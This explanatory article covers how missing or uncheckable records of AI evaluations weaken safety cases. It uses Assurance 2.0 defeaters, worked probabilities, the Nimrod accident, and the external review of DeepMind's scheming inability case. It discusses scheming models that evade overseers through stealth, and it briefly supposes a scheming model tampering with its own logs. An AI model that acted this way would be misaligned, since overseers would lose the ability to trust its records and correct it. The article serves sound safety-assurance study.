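# Gaps in the provenance of evidence in AI safety cases, and how reviewers attack them

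## What a safety case is, and what the provenance of its evidence means

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The UK nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas producers and the railways adopted it after major accidents in the late 1980s, and high-rise housing followed after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). The rationale is that a regulator can set the goal, but the people who build and run a system are better placed to decide how to meet it. They therefore make the case, and the regulator decides whether to accept it.

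AI researchers began to take a serious interest in safety cases in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed them for the most capable AI systems, for both self-regulation by companies and regulation by governments. Much of the evidence in such a case comes from tests that a developer ran on its own model and then summarised. A reader of the finished document sees a sentence and perhaps a number. Whether the reader should believe that sentence depends partly on its provenance: the record of who tested which system, when and with what tools, and what happened to the result afterwards.

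### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case has three parts. The claim is the statement the writer wants the reader to accept. The evidence is the facts offered to support it, and the argument explains why those facts, if sound, make the claim true.

Suppose a company wants to release a model and has to support the claim that the model cannot break into a corporate computer network on its own. As evidence, the company reports that the model completed 4 (2%) of the 200 practice break-ins its testers set. The argument is that real networks are harder to enter than the practice ones, that the testers gave the model every tool a customer could give it, and that a model that nearly always fails at the easy version will fail at the hard one. If customers have a tool that the testers lacked, the 2% figure is still correct, but the claim no longer follows from it.

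Writers of safety cases sometimes leave out the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects to a published AI example that puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no reasoning to connect them.

Test scores are only one kind of evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects AI safety cases to combine experiments with conceptual and mathematical arguments, facts about the company and the place of deployment, and what it calls negative evidence. An example of negative evidence is when a red team, a group whose job is to break the safeguards, fails to do so.

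### Who writes and reviews the cases in 2026

AI developers write their own safety cases and have an interest in concluding that their systems are safe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives confirmation bias and conflicted incentives as the reasons for bringing in outsiders. In many older industries, a regulator must find the case satisfactory before granting a safety certificate. AI safety cases have a more mixed group of reviewers: colleagues inside the company, evaluators given access by the company, government institutes, and academics who work from what the company has published.

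Anthropic publishes risk reports, which assess the catastrophic risk from its models. They serve many of the same purposes as a safety case, often with less formal structure. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025 and its report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Barrett and colleagues describe METR's reviews as the closest work to their own that they know of, but say that they, unlike METR, had only limited contact with the developer.

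OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in training on September 28, 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing well. It describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents, in which a model has acted against its developer's intentions.

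*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes several of the rules that bear directly on provenance. OpenAI wants to store full transcripts (inputs, outputs, tool calls and scores) of all reinforcement learning runs, evaluations and internally deployed agents in a form that nobody can alter. Someone who did not write the safety case must look for holes in its argument, independently assess the risk, and write a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any one of whom can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to verify what the case contains. If a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case, OpenAI is to start a prepared plan for pausing all the affected training.

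These are OpenAI's own rules, and according to Bu the company was still implementing them when it published them. In a separate document from May, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

In November OpenAI began letting in outside assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which are to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive.

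Feakins and colleagues make a more basic complaint, that AI developers tend to finish a model, test it, and argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this complaint by bringing the safety case forward into training. It is harder to say whether the resulting documents will be any good. Habli and colleagues warn that safety cases can degenerate into paperwork, a danger identified in the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. They also concede that industries have adopted safety cases because the method looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

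### What provenance records

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published *PROV-DM* (2013), a general scheme for recording provenance. The scheme has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses entities or produces new ones. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

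The scheme is not specific to any field, and it fits an AI test well. A snapshot (one fixed version of a model's weights) is an entity. The harness, which is the software that presents tasks to the model, gives it tools, and records and scores what it does, is also an entity. Running the test is an activity that uses both and produces another entity, the transcript. The engineer who ran the test is an agent, and so is the company the engineer acted for.

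Put this way, provenance answers a short run of questions:

- Which entity went into the test, and exactly which version of it?
- What activity produced the result, when, and according to what plan?
- Who carried out the work, and who answers for it?
- From which earlier entity does this number or this sentence derive?

The words "exactly which version" matter because something can change and still go by the same name. In an example from W3C, someone drives a car from Boston to Cambridge, and the scheme can treat the car before and after the trip as two separate entities because its location has changed. The same difficulty arises, with more at stake, when a developer keeps training a model and selling it under one product name.

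The output of an activity also does not necessarily derive from everything used in that activity. An artist may mix a paint while working on a picture but never apply it to the canvas, in which case the picture does not derive from that paint. Likewise, a company can run a test while preparing a safety case, and mention the test in the text, without the conclusion depending on the result.

A provenance record captures someone's account of what happened, as *The PROV Data Model* explains in the documentation for prov, a software package that implements the W3C provenance scheme. Two people can give conflicting accounts, and the scheme accepts both. A reviewer who receives a complete record therefore still has to ask who wrote it and whether anything independent confirms it.

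Provenance probably matters most for negative evidence. AISI points out that a failed search for problems supports a safety case only if there are positive reasons to think the search was reliable, for instance that the red team was capable and had good reason to try hard. If the only surviving record is a statement that testers found nothing, a reader cannot tell how hard they searched.

### The evidence chain

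Six links connect a test to the sentence about it in a safety case: the system tested, the test run, the raw record, the analysis, the summary and the published text. A provenance gap is a point where the record of these links is missing, incomplete, contradictory or impossible for the reviewer to check. The invented company above, whose model completed 2% of its practice break-ins, could have a gap at any of these links.

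| Link | What a reviewer needs to know | Example of a break |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | The exact snapshot, and the tools and safeguards around it | The log gives only the product name, and the company served two snapshots under that name in the same month |
| Test run | Who ran the test, when, and with which harness and settings | Nobody kept the settings, so nobody can tell whether the model had a working command line |
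| Raw record | What the model did in every run | An engineer deleted the transcripts once the harness had scored them |
| Analysis | How the analyst got from the transcripts to the figure | The analyst discarded some runs as technical failures, repeated them, and kept no list |
| Summary | Which result of the analysis the internal write-up reports | The analysis has one figure for a single try at each task and another for the best of ten tries; the internal memo has "2%" and no label |
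| Published text | Which internal document the sentence rests on | The safety case has the phrase "negligible ability" and a reference to "internal testing", with no number and no named document |

Any of these breaks prevents a reviewer from checking the 2% figure, which gives the reviewer grounds for a defeater, a reason to doubt a step in the case. It does not show that the figure is wrong, or that the model can hack into networks. Care at later links does not make up for a break at an earlier one. For example, the published sentence may match the memo, and the memo may match the analysis, while all three describe a snapshot that the company never released.

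OpenAI's rule about unalterable transcripts would protect the raw record, but an analyst can still drop runs and a writer can still overstate a result. At those later steps, the guidelines rely on the auditors and on whoever writes the dissent report.

### Provenance, validity and relevance

A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and relevant if what it is meant to measure bears on the claim at hand. Evidence can have any one of provenance, validity and relevance without the other two, as three pieces of evidence for the claim about network break-ins show.

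Evidence can have clear provenance and still not support the claim it is cited for. Suppose testers quiz the release snapshot on the names of chemicals, keep every transcript, and present the score as a measure of skill at planning laboratory work. Anyone can trace the score to its source, but the quiz doesn't test planning, and skill at planning laboratory work has no bearing on whether the model can break into networks.

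In this example, the evidence has only validity. The model plans real laboratory procedures, and chemists carry them out to see whether they work. This measures planning skill well. But nobody recorded which model took the test, and the subject is still chemistry.

This evidence is relevant to the claim but unreliable. The testers had the model try to break into practice networks, which is the skill the claim is about. But a fault in the networks meant that nobody could have broken into most of them, so the low score reflects the fault. The transcripts are also gone.

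The last of these is the most dangerous in practice, because a reader who sees a reassuring score on a test of the right subject has little reason to look further. It also shows how the properties interact, since a reviewer who had the transcripts might have spotted the fault in an afternoon.

Barrett and colleagues used a similar division when they assessed the tests in a real safety case. They asked whether the tasks were a reasonable stand-in for the capability in question, whether the results robustly showed poor performance, and how far those results carried over to the claim about deployment. The first question is about validity, and the third is close to relevance. Their scheme has no separate category for provenance, but reviewers probably can't determine whether results are robust without knowing where they came from.

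### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

They were weighing a safety case that Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. It deals with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The top claim, as Barrett and colleagues restate it, is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm in this way. DeepMind makes the claim for "internal deployment", meaning use inside the company. Because the claim is about ability, DeepMind does not have to prove that the model's aims are good, which would be much harder.

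The argument has two branches. In one, DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of the most capable humans to cause severe harm. Situational awareness is a model's grasp of what it is and of its circumstances, and stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. The evidence is published literature and DeepMind's own threat modelling, which is its reasoning about how harm could come about. DeepMind appeals to expert consensus for the need for situational awareness, citing two sources. It bases the need for stealth on a comparison with human employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under comparable oversight would need to match those people.

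In the other branch, DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth or lacks sufficient situational awareness. The evidence is the model's performance on proxy tasks, artificial exercises that stand in for the real behaviour. DeepMind has open-sourced these evaluations.

Write H for "the model can cause severe harm by scheming", S for "it has top human-level stealth" and A for "it has sufficient situational awareness". The argument then runs:

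- H requires both S and A.
- Either S is false or A is false.
- Therefore H is false.

The conclusion follows if both premises hold. Since harm is supposed to require both abilities, DeepMind needs to show only that the model lacks one of them. But the value of the test results then depends on the premise that harm requires both. If a model could do severe harm without much stealth, a poor score on the stealth tasks would not be reassuring, however carefully DeepMind had recorded it.

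The branches also need different kinds of tracing. A score on a proxy task leads back to a snapshot, a harness and a set of transcripts, while expert consensus and threat modelling lead back to cited papers and the judgement of particular people.

The outside review, published in April 2026, came from researchers at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. A team of six each spent about one day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified the intent of the top claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise the team relied on public documents. Barrett and colleagues praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure but found important gaps. For example, they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as research.

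## How a provenance gap weakens a case

A provenance gap alone is usually not evidence either way about whether the system is dangerous. For the invented company whose model completed 4 of 200 practice break-ins, the log might give only a product name that covered two snapshots, so a reviewer can't tell which one was tested. The model on sale may still be as harmless as the company believes, but the company can no longer cite the 2% success rate as a reason to believe this, and a safety case is meant to supply such reasons.

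### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence does not show the claim to be true, though the claim may still be true. The distinction comes from the philosopher John Pollock. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) made it part of a method for writing and challenging safety cases. The outside reviewers of the Google DeepMind case, including Bloomfield, used that method in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

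The invented company whose model completed 4 of 200 practice break-ins claims that the model cannot take over a real corporate network without help. If an outside tester watched the model do so, that would rebut the claim, and the company would have to change the model or give up the claim. A log that gives only a product name shared by two snapshots only undercuts the claim. The company might answer that objection in an hour by finding a server record that shows which snapshot was running, or it might have to repeat all 200 tests.

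Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of undercutting in which the evidence comes from an earlier version of the system. Engineers want to show that their test oracle, the means of judging whether a system's output is correct, is sound. They report that they validated it extensively against the previous version, but the requirements have changed a little since then. The old validation doesn't show how the oracle handles the changed requirements, so without further information Bloomfield and Rushby give it no weight, even though nobody has found a fault in the oracle. An AI developer would be in the same position if it checked an automated grader on last year's transcripts and then used it to score this year's model.

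*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes a third category, the undermining defeater. It challenges the evidence itself, while an undercutting defeater challenges a step in the argument. Under this scheme, a deleted transcript would probably count as an undermining defeater. The 2020 paper has only two categories, and its broader definition of undercutting covers challenges to both the evidence and the argument.

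In the 2022 report, a claim can be true, false or unsupported. When a reviewer attaches a defeater to a claim, the claim becomes unsupported until someone answers the defeater. If the defeater proves correct, the claim normally stays unsupported rather than becoming false. Every claim that depends on it becomes unsupported too. A false claim does not make the claims that depend on it false, because it is a fallacy to argue that if A implies B and A is false, then B is false. For example, even if the company turns out not to have given its testers every tool that customers have, the model might also fail with the missing tool.

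Some gaps rebut a claim. A safety case may contain claims about the record itself, such as "we tested the snapshot that we released", and a log showing that the tests used a different snapshot proves that claim false. The higher-level claim about network break-ins is still only unsupported. A gap can also lead a reviewer to evidence that rebuts a claim. For example, an analyst who recovers discarded runs may find successful break-ins among them.

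Under Assurance 2.0, a reviewer can stop a case with an undercutting defeater, without showing that the system is dangerous. The method requires "indefeasible" justification, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. A case can still pass with incomplete records, because Bloomfield and Rushby allow residual doubts if someone has examined each one, judged the risk small enough, and recorded the decision to accept it.

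### From an item of evidence to a useful claim

Assurance 2.0 divides the use of evidence into two steps. The lower step goes from the evidence to a claim about something measured, and the upper step goes from there to a claim about something useful. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, define the measured claim as what the evidence is, and the useful claim as what the evidence means. For the invented company, the steps would look like this:

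- **Evidence:** a results file with 4 successes in 200 attempts.
- **Measured claim:** the snapshot that customers will get, with the tools they will have, completed 4 of the 200 practice break-ins.
- **Useful claim:** the model cannot break into a corporate network on its own.

Provenance matters at the lower step, where the measured claim depends on what Bloomfield and Rushby call a side-claim, an extra condition that must hold for the step to work. Here the side-claim is that the item tested was the real one, that the oracle and the harness were trustworthy, and that the testers correctly followed a sound procedure. The upper step needs a theory, such as why real networks would be harder to enter than practice ones. Even a very good theory cannot resolve a doubt about which snapshot was tested.

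Writers who merge the two steps can hide a provenance gap without meaning to. In an example from the 2020 paper, an analyst concludes directly from a test report that a system is reliable. When the analyst separates the steps, the measured claim is only "Passed N tests", which almost any system will eventually achieve if failures are ignored. The analyst must instead claim that the system met N successive demands without failure and had no other failures. To support that claim, the record must include every run, not just the passes.

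The best-known example is from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force examined damage on planes returning from combat to decide where to add armour. It found 1.73 bullet holes per square foot on the fuselage and 1.11 on the engines. Every plane in the sample had survived, so the figures showed where a plane could take damage and still fly home. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended putting the armour where there were no holes, rather than on the fuselage, which had seemed the obvious choice. Bloomfield and Rushby use the story to show a mismatch between the measured claim, about damage, and the useful claim, about survival. The story is also about provenance, since Wald could not have corrected the inference without knowing where the planes in the sample came from.

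They recommend keeping results and provenance in a single package. For a software test, the package would contain the results, the test suite, the oracle, the method of generating tests, the platform, and the versions of the software and its requirements. A cryptographic checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files, would cover the whole package. Specialists could then review the evidence as a unit, and the main argument would not have to list individual test results.

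Evidence about provenance has its own provenance, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that this could become "horribly recursive". It suggests that where many results depend on the same arguments for trusting the evidence, the writer can make those arguments once, under a separate top-level claim. This shortens the case but leaves open where questions about provenance should stop. In practice they probably have to stop at something the reviewer can check directly, or at a person or organisation the reviewer has independent grounds to trust.

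### What an unreliable record does to a good result

A short calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much a doubtful record can weaken a safety case.

A safe system passes a certain test with probability a = 0.95, and a dangerous one passes with probability b = 0.05. If the record is sound, a pass is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely from a safe system as from a dangerous one, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Alan Turing and I. J. Good weighed evidence this way in their wartime codebreaking, with Good taking the logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 1 means the result is equally likely from either kind of system, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

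Now let the record be unreliable with probability q. Perhaps someone tested the wrong snapshot, or a bug in the harness scored failures as passes. In that event the report contains a pass with probability u = 0.9, whether the system is safe or dangerous. The likelihood ratio of a reported pass is then:

((1 − q)a + qu) / ((1 − q)b + qu)

The numerator is the probability that a safe system gets a reported pass, and the denominator is the same probability for a dangerous system. A reviewer who initially sees a 20% chance of danger starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of safety and multiplies them by the ratio. If the record is sound, the odds become 76 to 1, which leaves a 1.3% chance of danger.

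| Chance that the record is unreliable (q) | Reported pass if safe | Reported pass if dangerous | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 19 | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.945 | 0.135 | 7.0 | 3.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.935 | 0.305 | 3.1 | 7.5% |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 1 | 20% |

Almost all of the loss comes from false passes. As q rises from 0 to 0.1, a safe system's chance of a reported pass hardly changes, while a dangerous system's chance nearly triples. If the reviewer is certain the record is worthless, their estimate that the system is dangerous returns to the original 20%. This is an example of undercutting, which removes reassurance without adding evidence of danger.

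A better test cannot make up for the weak record. Suppose the test is perfect, so every safe system passes and every dangerous one fails. At q = 0.1 the ratio is then 0.99/0.09 = 11, which is better than 7 but well below the 19 that the imperfect test achieved with a sound record. A dangerous system can still get a pass, but only through a bad record.

The result also depends on how records go wrong. If a faulty record produced a pass only half the time, the ratio at q = 0.1 would be 9.5 instead of 7. More worryingly, records may be less reliable when the system is dangerous. A developer with a disappointing result has more reason to rerun the test, and a model that schemes might tamper with its own logs. If the record is unreliable 5% of the time for safe systems and 30% for dangerous ones, the ratio falls to 3.1, about the same as if every record had a 30% chance of being unreliable.

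Bloomfield and Rushby use a simpler calculation for the same situation, multiplying confidence in the claim, given the evidence, by confidence in the side-claim about provenance. With 0.95 for the claim and 0.80 for the side-claim, the product is 0.76. A more cautious version adds the doubts (0.05 and 0.20) and subtracts the total from 1, which gives 0.75. Both figures measure confidence that the claim is true and the record is sound. The claim could also be true if the record is bad, so neither figure is the probability that the system is safe.

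### Several results from one source

Safety cases rarely depend on a single test. Passing several tests may compensate for doubtful records, depending on what those records have in common.

Take three passes at q = 0.1. If the tests are separate and their records fail independently, the reviewer can multiply the ratios: 7 × 7 × 7 = 343. The chance of danger falls from 20% to about 0.07%. But suppose that one pipeline, with the same harness, log and analysis script, lies behind all three results. There is a 10% chance that it is faulty, and if it is, each test yields a reported pass with probability 0.9 regardless of the truth. The ratio is then:

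((1 − q)a³ + qu³) / ((1 − q)b³ + qu³)

If three passes are reported through one pipeline that has a 10% chance of being faulty, they are about 11.6 times as likely for a safe system as for a dangerous one. The chance of danger is then 2.1%, roughly thirty times as high as with independent records. The later passes add little. If a dangerous system has two reported passes, the pipeline is almost certainly faulty, and the probability of a third pass is 0.88. For a safe system with two passes it is 0.95, so the third test barely distinguishes between them. Even ten passes through this pipeline give a ratio of only about 16. Reducing the chance of a faulty pipeline from 10% to 1% would help far more, raising the ratio for three passes to about 115.

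Bloomfield and Rushby use conditional probability to derive a general rule, which is to look for new evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, even to someone who had seen the evidence so far. After a series of successful tests, another success is expected, so they suggest a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis, in which engineers examine a program without running it. An AI developer could have an outside team run the test with the team's own harness and logs, though both teams might still receive the wrong snapshot from the same server.

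Shared sources are easy to miss because the claims that depend on them can look unrelated. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a computer that must keep its tasks apart in both time and memory. The requirements are logically separate, but the same operating system kernel may enforce both. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 framework for assessing robots and other physical AI systems, warns against pooling evidence without considering dependence and common causes of failure. In the DeepMind case, Barrett and colleagues judged the stealth evaluations to be less independent than their number suggested.

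### How far to trust the numbers

No reviewer of a real case knows q. When the record is missing, the reviewer usually has little basis for estimating it, because often nobody kept the material that would show how frequently the pipeline fails.

Barrett and colleagues tried to weigh the DeepMind evidence by asking whether each body of results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They left numerical estimates out of their main text because the likelihoods were highly subjective, the items of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing and carried over to deployment. Instead, they used five verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They graded the stealth results "moderate" for the narrow claim about DeepMind's own tasks and "weak" for the broader claim about deployment. The two reviewers who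 did this work found it a valuable discipline but said the outputs were not directly useful.

Calculating confidence in a whole case is also unreliable. Graydon and Holloway, whose study Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, examined 12 proposed methods and found that every one could produce implausible results when they altered the examples its inventors had supplied. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these methods were trying to judge the logic of a case and the strength of its evidence at the same time. They would use numbers only after a case has passed a logical check. Even then, confidence can fall quickly. In their example, every claim depends on three subclaims and a side-claim. If each of those at the bottom has 99% confidence, the product is 96% one level up, then 85%, 52% and 7% at the next three levels.

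Bloomfield and Rushby's later report, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, presents a method that they say avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. They still treat logical examination and deliberate challenge as the primary tests of a case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a case about cyber misuse. It describes the method as useful for comparative judgements, even if an absolute probability for the top claim is out of reach. It also reports that in a study of 19 practitioners, no more than two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence.

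The likelihood calculation is best used for the "what if" experiments that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. The 3.4% figure is not a reliable estimate, but across a wide range of inputs, a doubtful record limits what even an excellent test can show, provided that faulty records tend to produce passes. A reviewer can use this to decide whether to ask for another test or for the logs of the tests already done.

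### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in a speech to the nuclear industry, attributed the fire to fuel leaking onto hot pipes. The fire broke out in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

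BAE Systems drew up the aircraft's safety case with a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and the company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The government commissioned the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the loss. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and both included Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire around the hot-air duct, which BAE Systems had not properly assessed. For many of the open hazards, it had only vaguely recommended further work.

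An open hazard is an undercutting defeater. Here it meant that the safety case had not shown the danger to be under control, though it did not prove that the aircraft would catch fire. The people who accepted the case did not treat the open hazards this way because of what they heard at handover meetings in 2004. According to the review, BAE Systems gave the misleading impression at those meetings that it had completed the task and that the customer could sign it off, and it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The evidence chain broke at this summary, which presented a visibly unfinished analysis as complete.

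QinetiQ's role as adviser should have protected the ministry against this. But QinetiQ attended the same meetings as the project team and came away with the same false sense of security, so its agreement added little as a second opinion. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that the inquiry concluded the accident was avoidable and resulted from significant failures by all three organisations, including QinetiQ.

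The failure went well beyond provenance. The review found the work full of errors of fact, analysis and risk classification, and documenting that analysis perfectly would not have made the aircraft safe. But a reviewer who knew nothing about fuel systems could still have discovered that the safety case was incomplete by counting the hazards marked "Open".

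## Checking what was tested

Before weighing any result, a reviewer has to compare the system the testers ran with the system the claim covers.

### What has to match

Take the invented company whose model completed 4 of 200 practice break-ins. To apply the 2% figure to the model that customers will get, a reviewer needs a record of at least these things:

- The snapshot. Developers may test several before a release, and an outside auditor may see only an early one.
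- The system prompt, which is the standing instructions that a developer puts in front of every conversation. A line telling the model to refuse hacking requests could lower the score without changing what the model is able to do.
- The tools and the scaffold. A scaffold is code that lets a model work through a task in many steps, passing the results of each step back to it.
- The safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and whether the testers had them on or off.
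- The sampling settings, which include how random the model's output is and how much it may write. The number of tries at each task belongs in the same record.
- The date of the test, because a hosted service can change from one week to the next.
- The deployment setting: who will use the model, for what work, with which permissions and under whose supervision.

The tested and deployed systems don't always have to be identical. Testers who want to know the worst a model can do often switch its safeguards off, and a low score without safeguards is better evidence of inability than a low score with them. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that a test result can serve as an upper limit for real use if the test conditions make the dangerous behaviour more likely. The reviewer needs the record to tell whether a difference between the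 systems raises or lowers the result.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot, but that some of the dangerous-capability figures in its documentation are the highest score from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. If the released snapshot was one of those tested, the highest score can support a claim that the released model is no more capable than the figure suggests, but it doesn't show how the released snapshot scored.

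### Model X in deployment Y

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro left several of these points open. The top claim in its argument diagram is that "AI model X in deployment Y could not cause severe harm". Barrett and colleagues point out in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that X and Y are placeholders, while the evidence is about particular models. This wording would suit a template, but in a case for one model it leaves the reviewer to work out what X is. Google's model card, a short public description of the model, cites the safety case and mentions an experimental version labelled 03-25. A reviewer would want to know whether the stealth tests ran on that version and whether Google's staff went on to use the same one.

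The deployment setting, Y, is also unclear. DeepMind describes it as "internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Chrome. The case does not list which teams will use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. The same snapshot could run in a sealed research environment or edit Android's code, and its opportunities for harm would be very different. To settle this, reviewers would need records of which teams had the model, what it could access and which monitors were running. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves a similar question open, since the risk assessments it describes cover external deployments and "in some cases" internal ones.

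DeepMind did not publish a description of the complete system either, so the reviewers put together their own from the available information. Their description lists eleven components in four layers.

| Layer | Components |
|---|---|
| Human governance | The person who sets the task; the person who reviews the work and can intervene |
| Orchestration | The scaffold; the assembly of prompts and context; memory |
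| Inference | The language model |
| Control and execution | Access control; the gateway to tools; safety monitors; logging; incident response |

According to Barrett and colleagues, DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. Some were practical, such as having the model modify a configuration file, but they did not reproduce the combination of tools, memory and monitors it would have in real use.

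The other ten components can supply what the language model lacks. A model with poor situational awareness may get information about its situation from its prompt, the files it opens or notes it kept in earlier sessions. A scaffold can chain steps that each look harmless. DeepMind's low scores could therefore be accurate for the language model but understate the deployed system's capabilities. A reviewer has to ask whether the test included each component, and which version.

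The reviewers suggest that DeepMind either test the deployed system or narrow the claim to what it tested. Narrowing the claim takes almost no work, but a claim about a language model on its own is not much help to someone deciding whether to give it access to Google's code. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends evaluating the configuration that will be deployed, because changes to memory, tool policies or workflows can alter behaviour even when the weights stay the same. The eleven-component model is the reviewers' reconstruction and may not match DeepMind's real set-up, but DeepMind could settle the question by publishing its own model of the system.

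DeepMind also expects its case to hold for "immediate successors" of the model within four months. The reviewers call this boundary informal because DeepMind ties it to no measurable criterion. DeepMind is therefore using a result about Gemini 2.5 Pro as evidence about a model that may not have existed when the test ran, and only the four-month window connects the two.

### Why a product name does not identify a model

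A product name such as "Gemini 2.5 Pro" or "GPT-5" is not enough to identify the model that was tested, because providers change the models behind these names. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then reversed it within four days, without changing the model's name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that researchers who had tested GPT-4o days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

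Abraham and Bucknall checked the public documents of nine AI providers. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned models, and seven publish quantitative safety results. Only Anthropic names the exact snapshot it evaluated, and none of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one in the safety document. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 safety results are for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI does not say how that name corresponds to the other two. The survey covers only public information, so the providers may well have internal records that connect the tested models to the deployed ones, and a reviewer with inside access should ask for them.

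Dated names are better, but parts of the system may still change under the same name. Ristea and Mavroudis define when a name is stable. Write i for the name, c for an occasion on which someone uses it, and r(i; c) for the configuration that responds. The name is stable over a set of occasions C if r(i; c) is the same for every c in C. They call a safety claim "bound" if the name it uses leads to a real configuration and is stable over all the occasions on which people will rely on the claim. An unbound claim may be true of the system that the testers ran, but nobody can reliably get back to that system from the name.

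They then tested a field called system_fingerprint, which OpenAI attaches to some responses to identify the configuration behind them. For two months they sent the same prompt, with the same settings and from the same account, to six OpenAI model names, and collected 69,600 fingerprints. The four dated names each produced between 37 and 163 different values, and no value accounted for more than 18.8% of the responses under any name. The fingerprint therefore cannot be used to identify a tested system. The result is weaker evidence that the models themselves changed, because OpenAI does not document exactly what the field means, and a hardware change might alter it.

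Testing a model through another company makes it harder to be sure what was tested. Microsoft's Azure service applies default content filters that OpenAI's own service does not, so the same OpenAI model can behave differently on each. Some unofficial resellers serve a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 24 endpoints, the addresses at which such services offer particular models, and found that one advertised as "GPT-4o-mini" behaved like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The two models scored 44.61% and 42.93% on GPQA, a test of science questions, so a tester who used only that benchmark would probably not have noticed the substitution. The gap was wider on a mathematics test, where they scored 14.44% and 3.33%.

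A tester can check whether a reseller has substituted another model by asking questions that different models answer differently. *KBF* (2026) did this with facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. The method caught all 155 substitutions in a controlled trial, with no false alarms, and then found that 7 of 28 real reseller endpoints did not match the model they advertised. An academic who buys access from a reseller should run such a check before publishing anything about the model.

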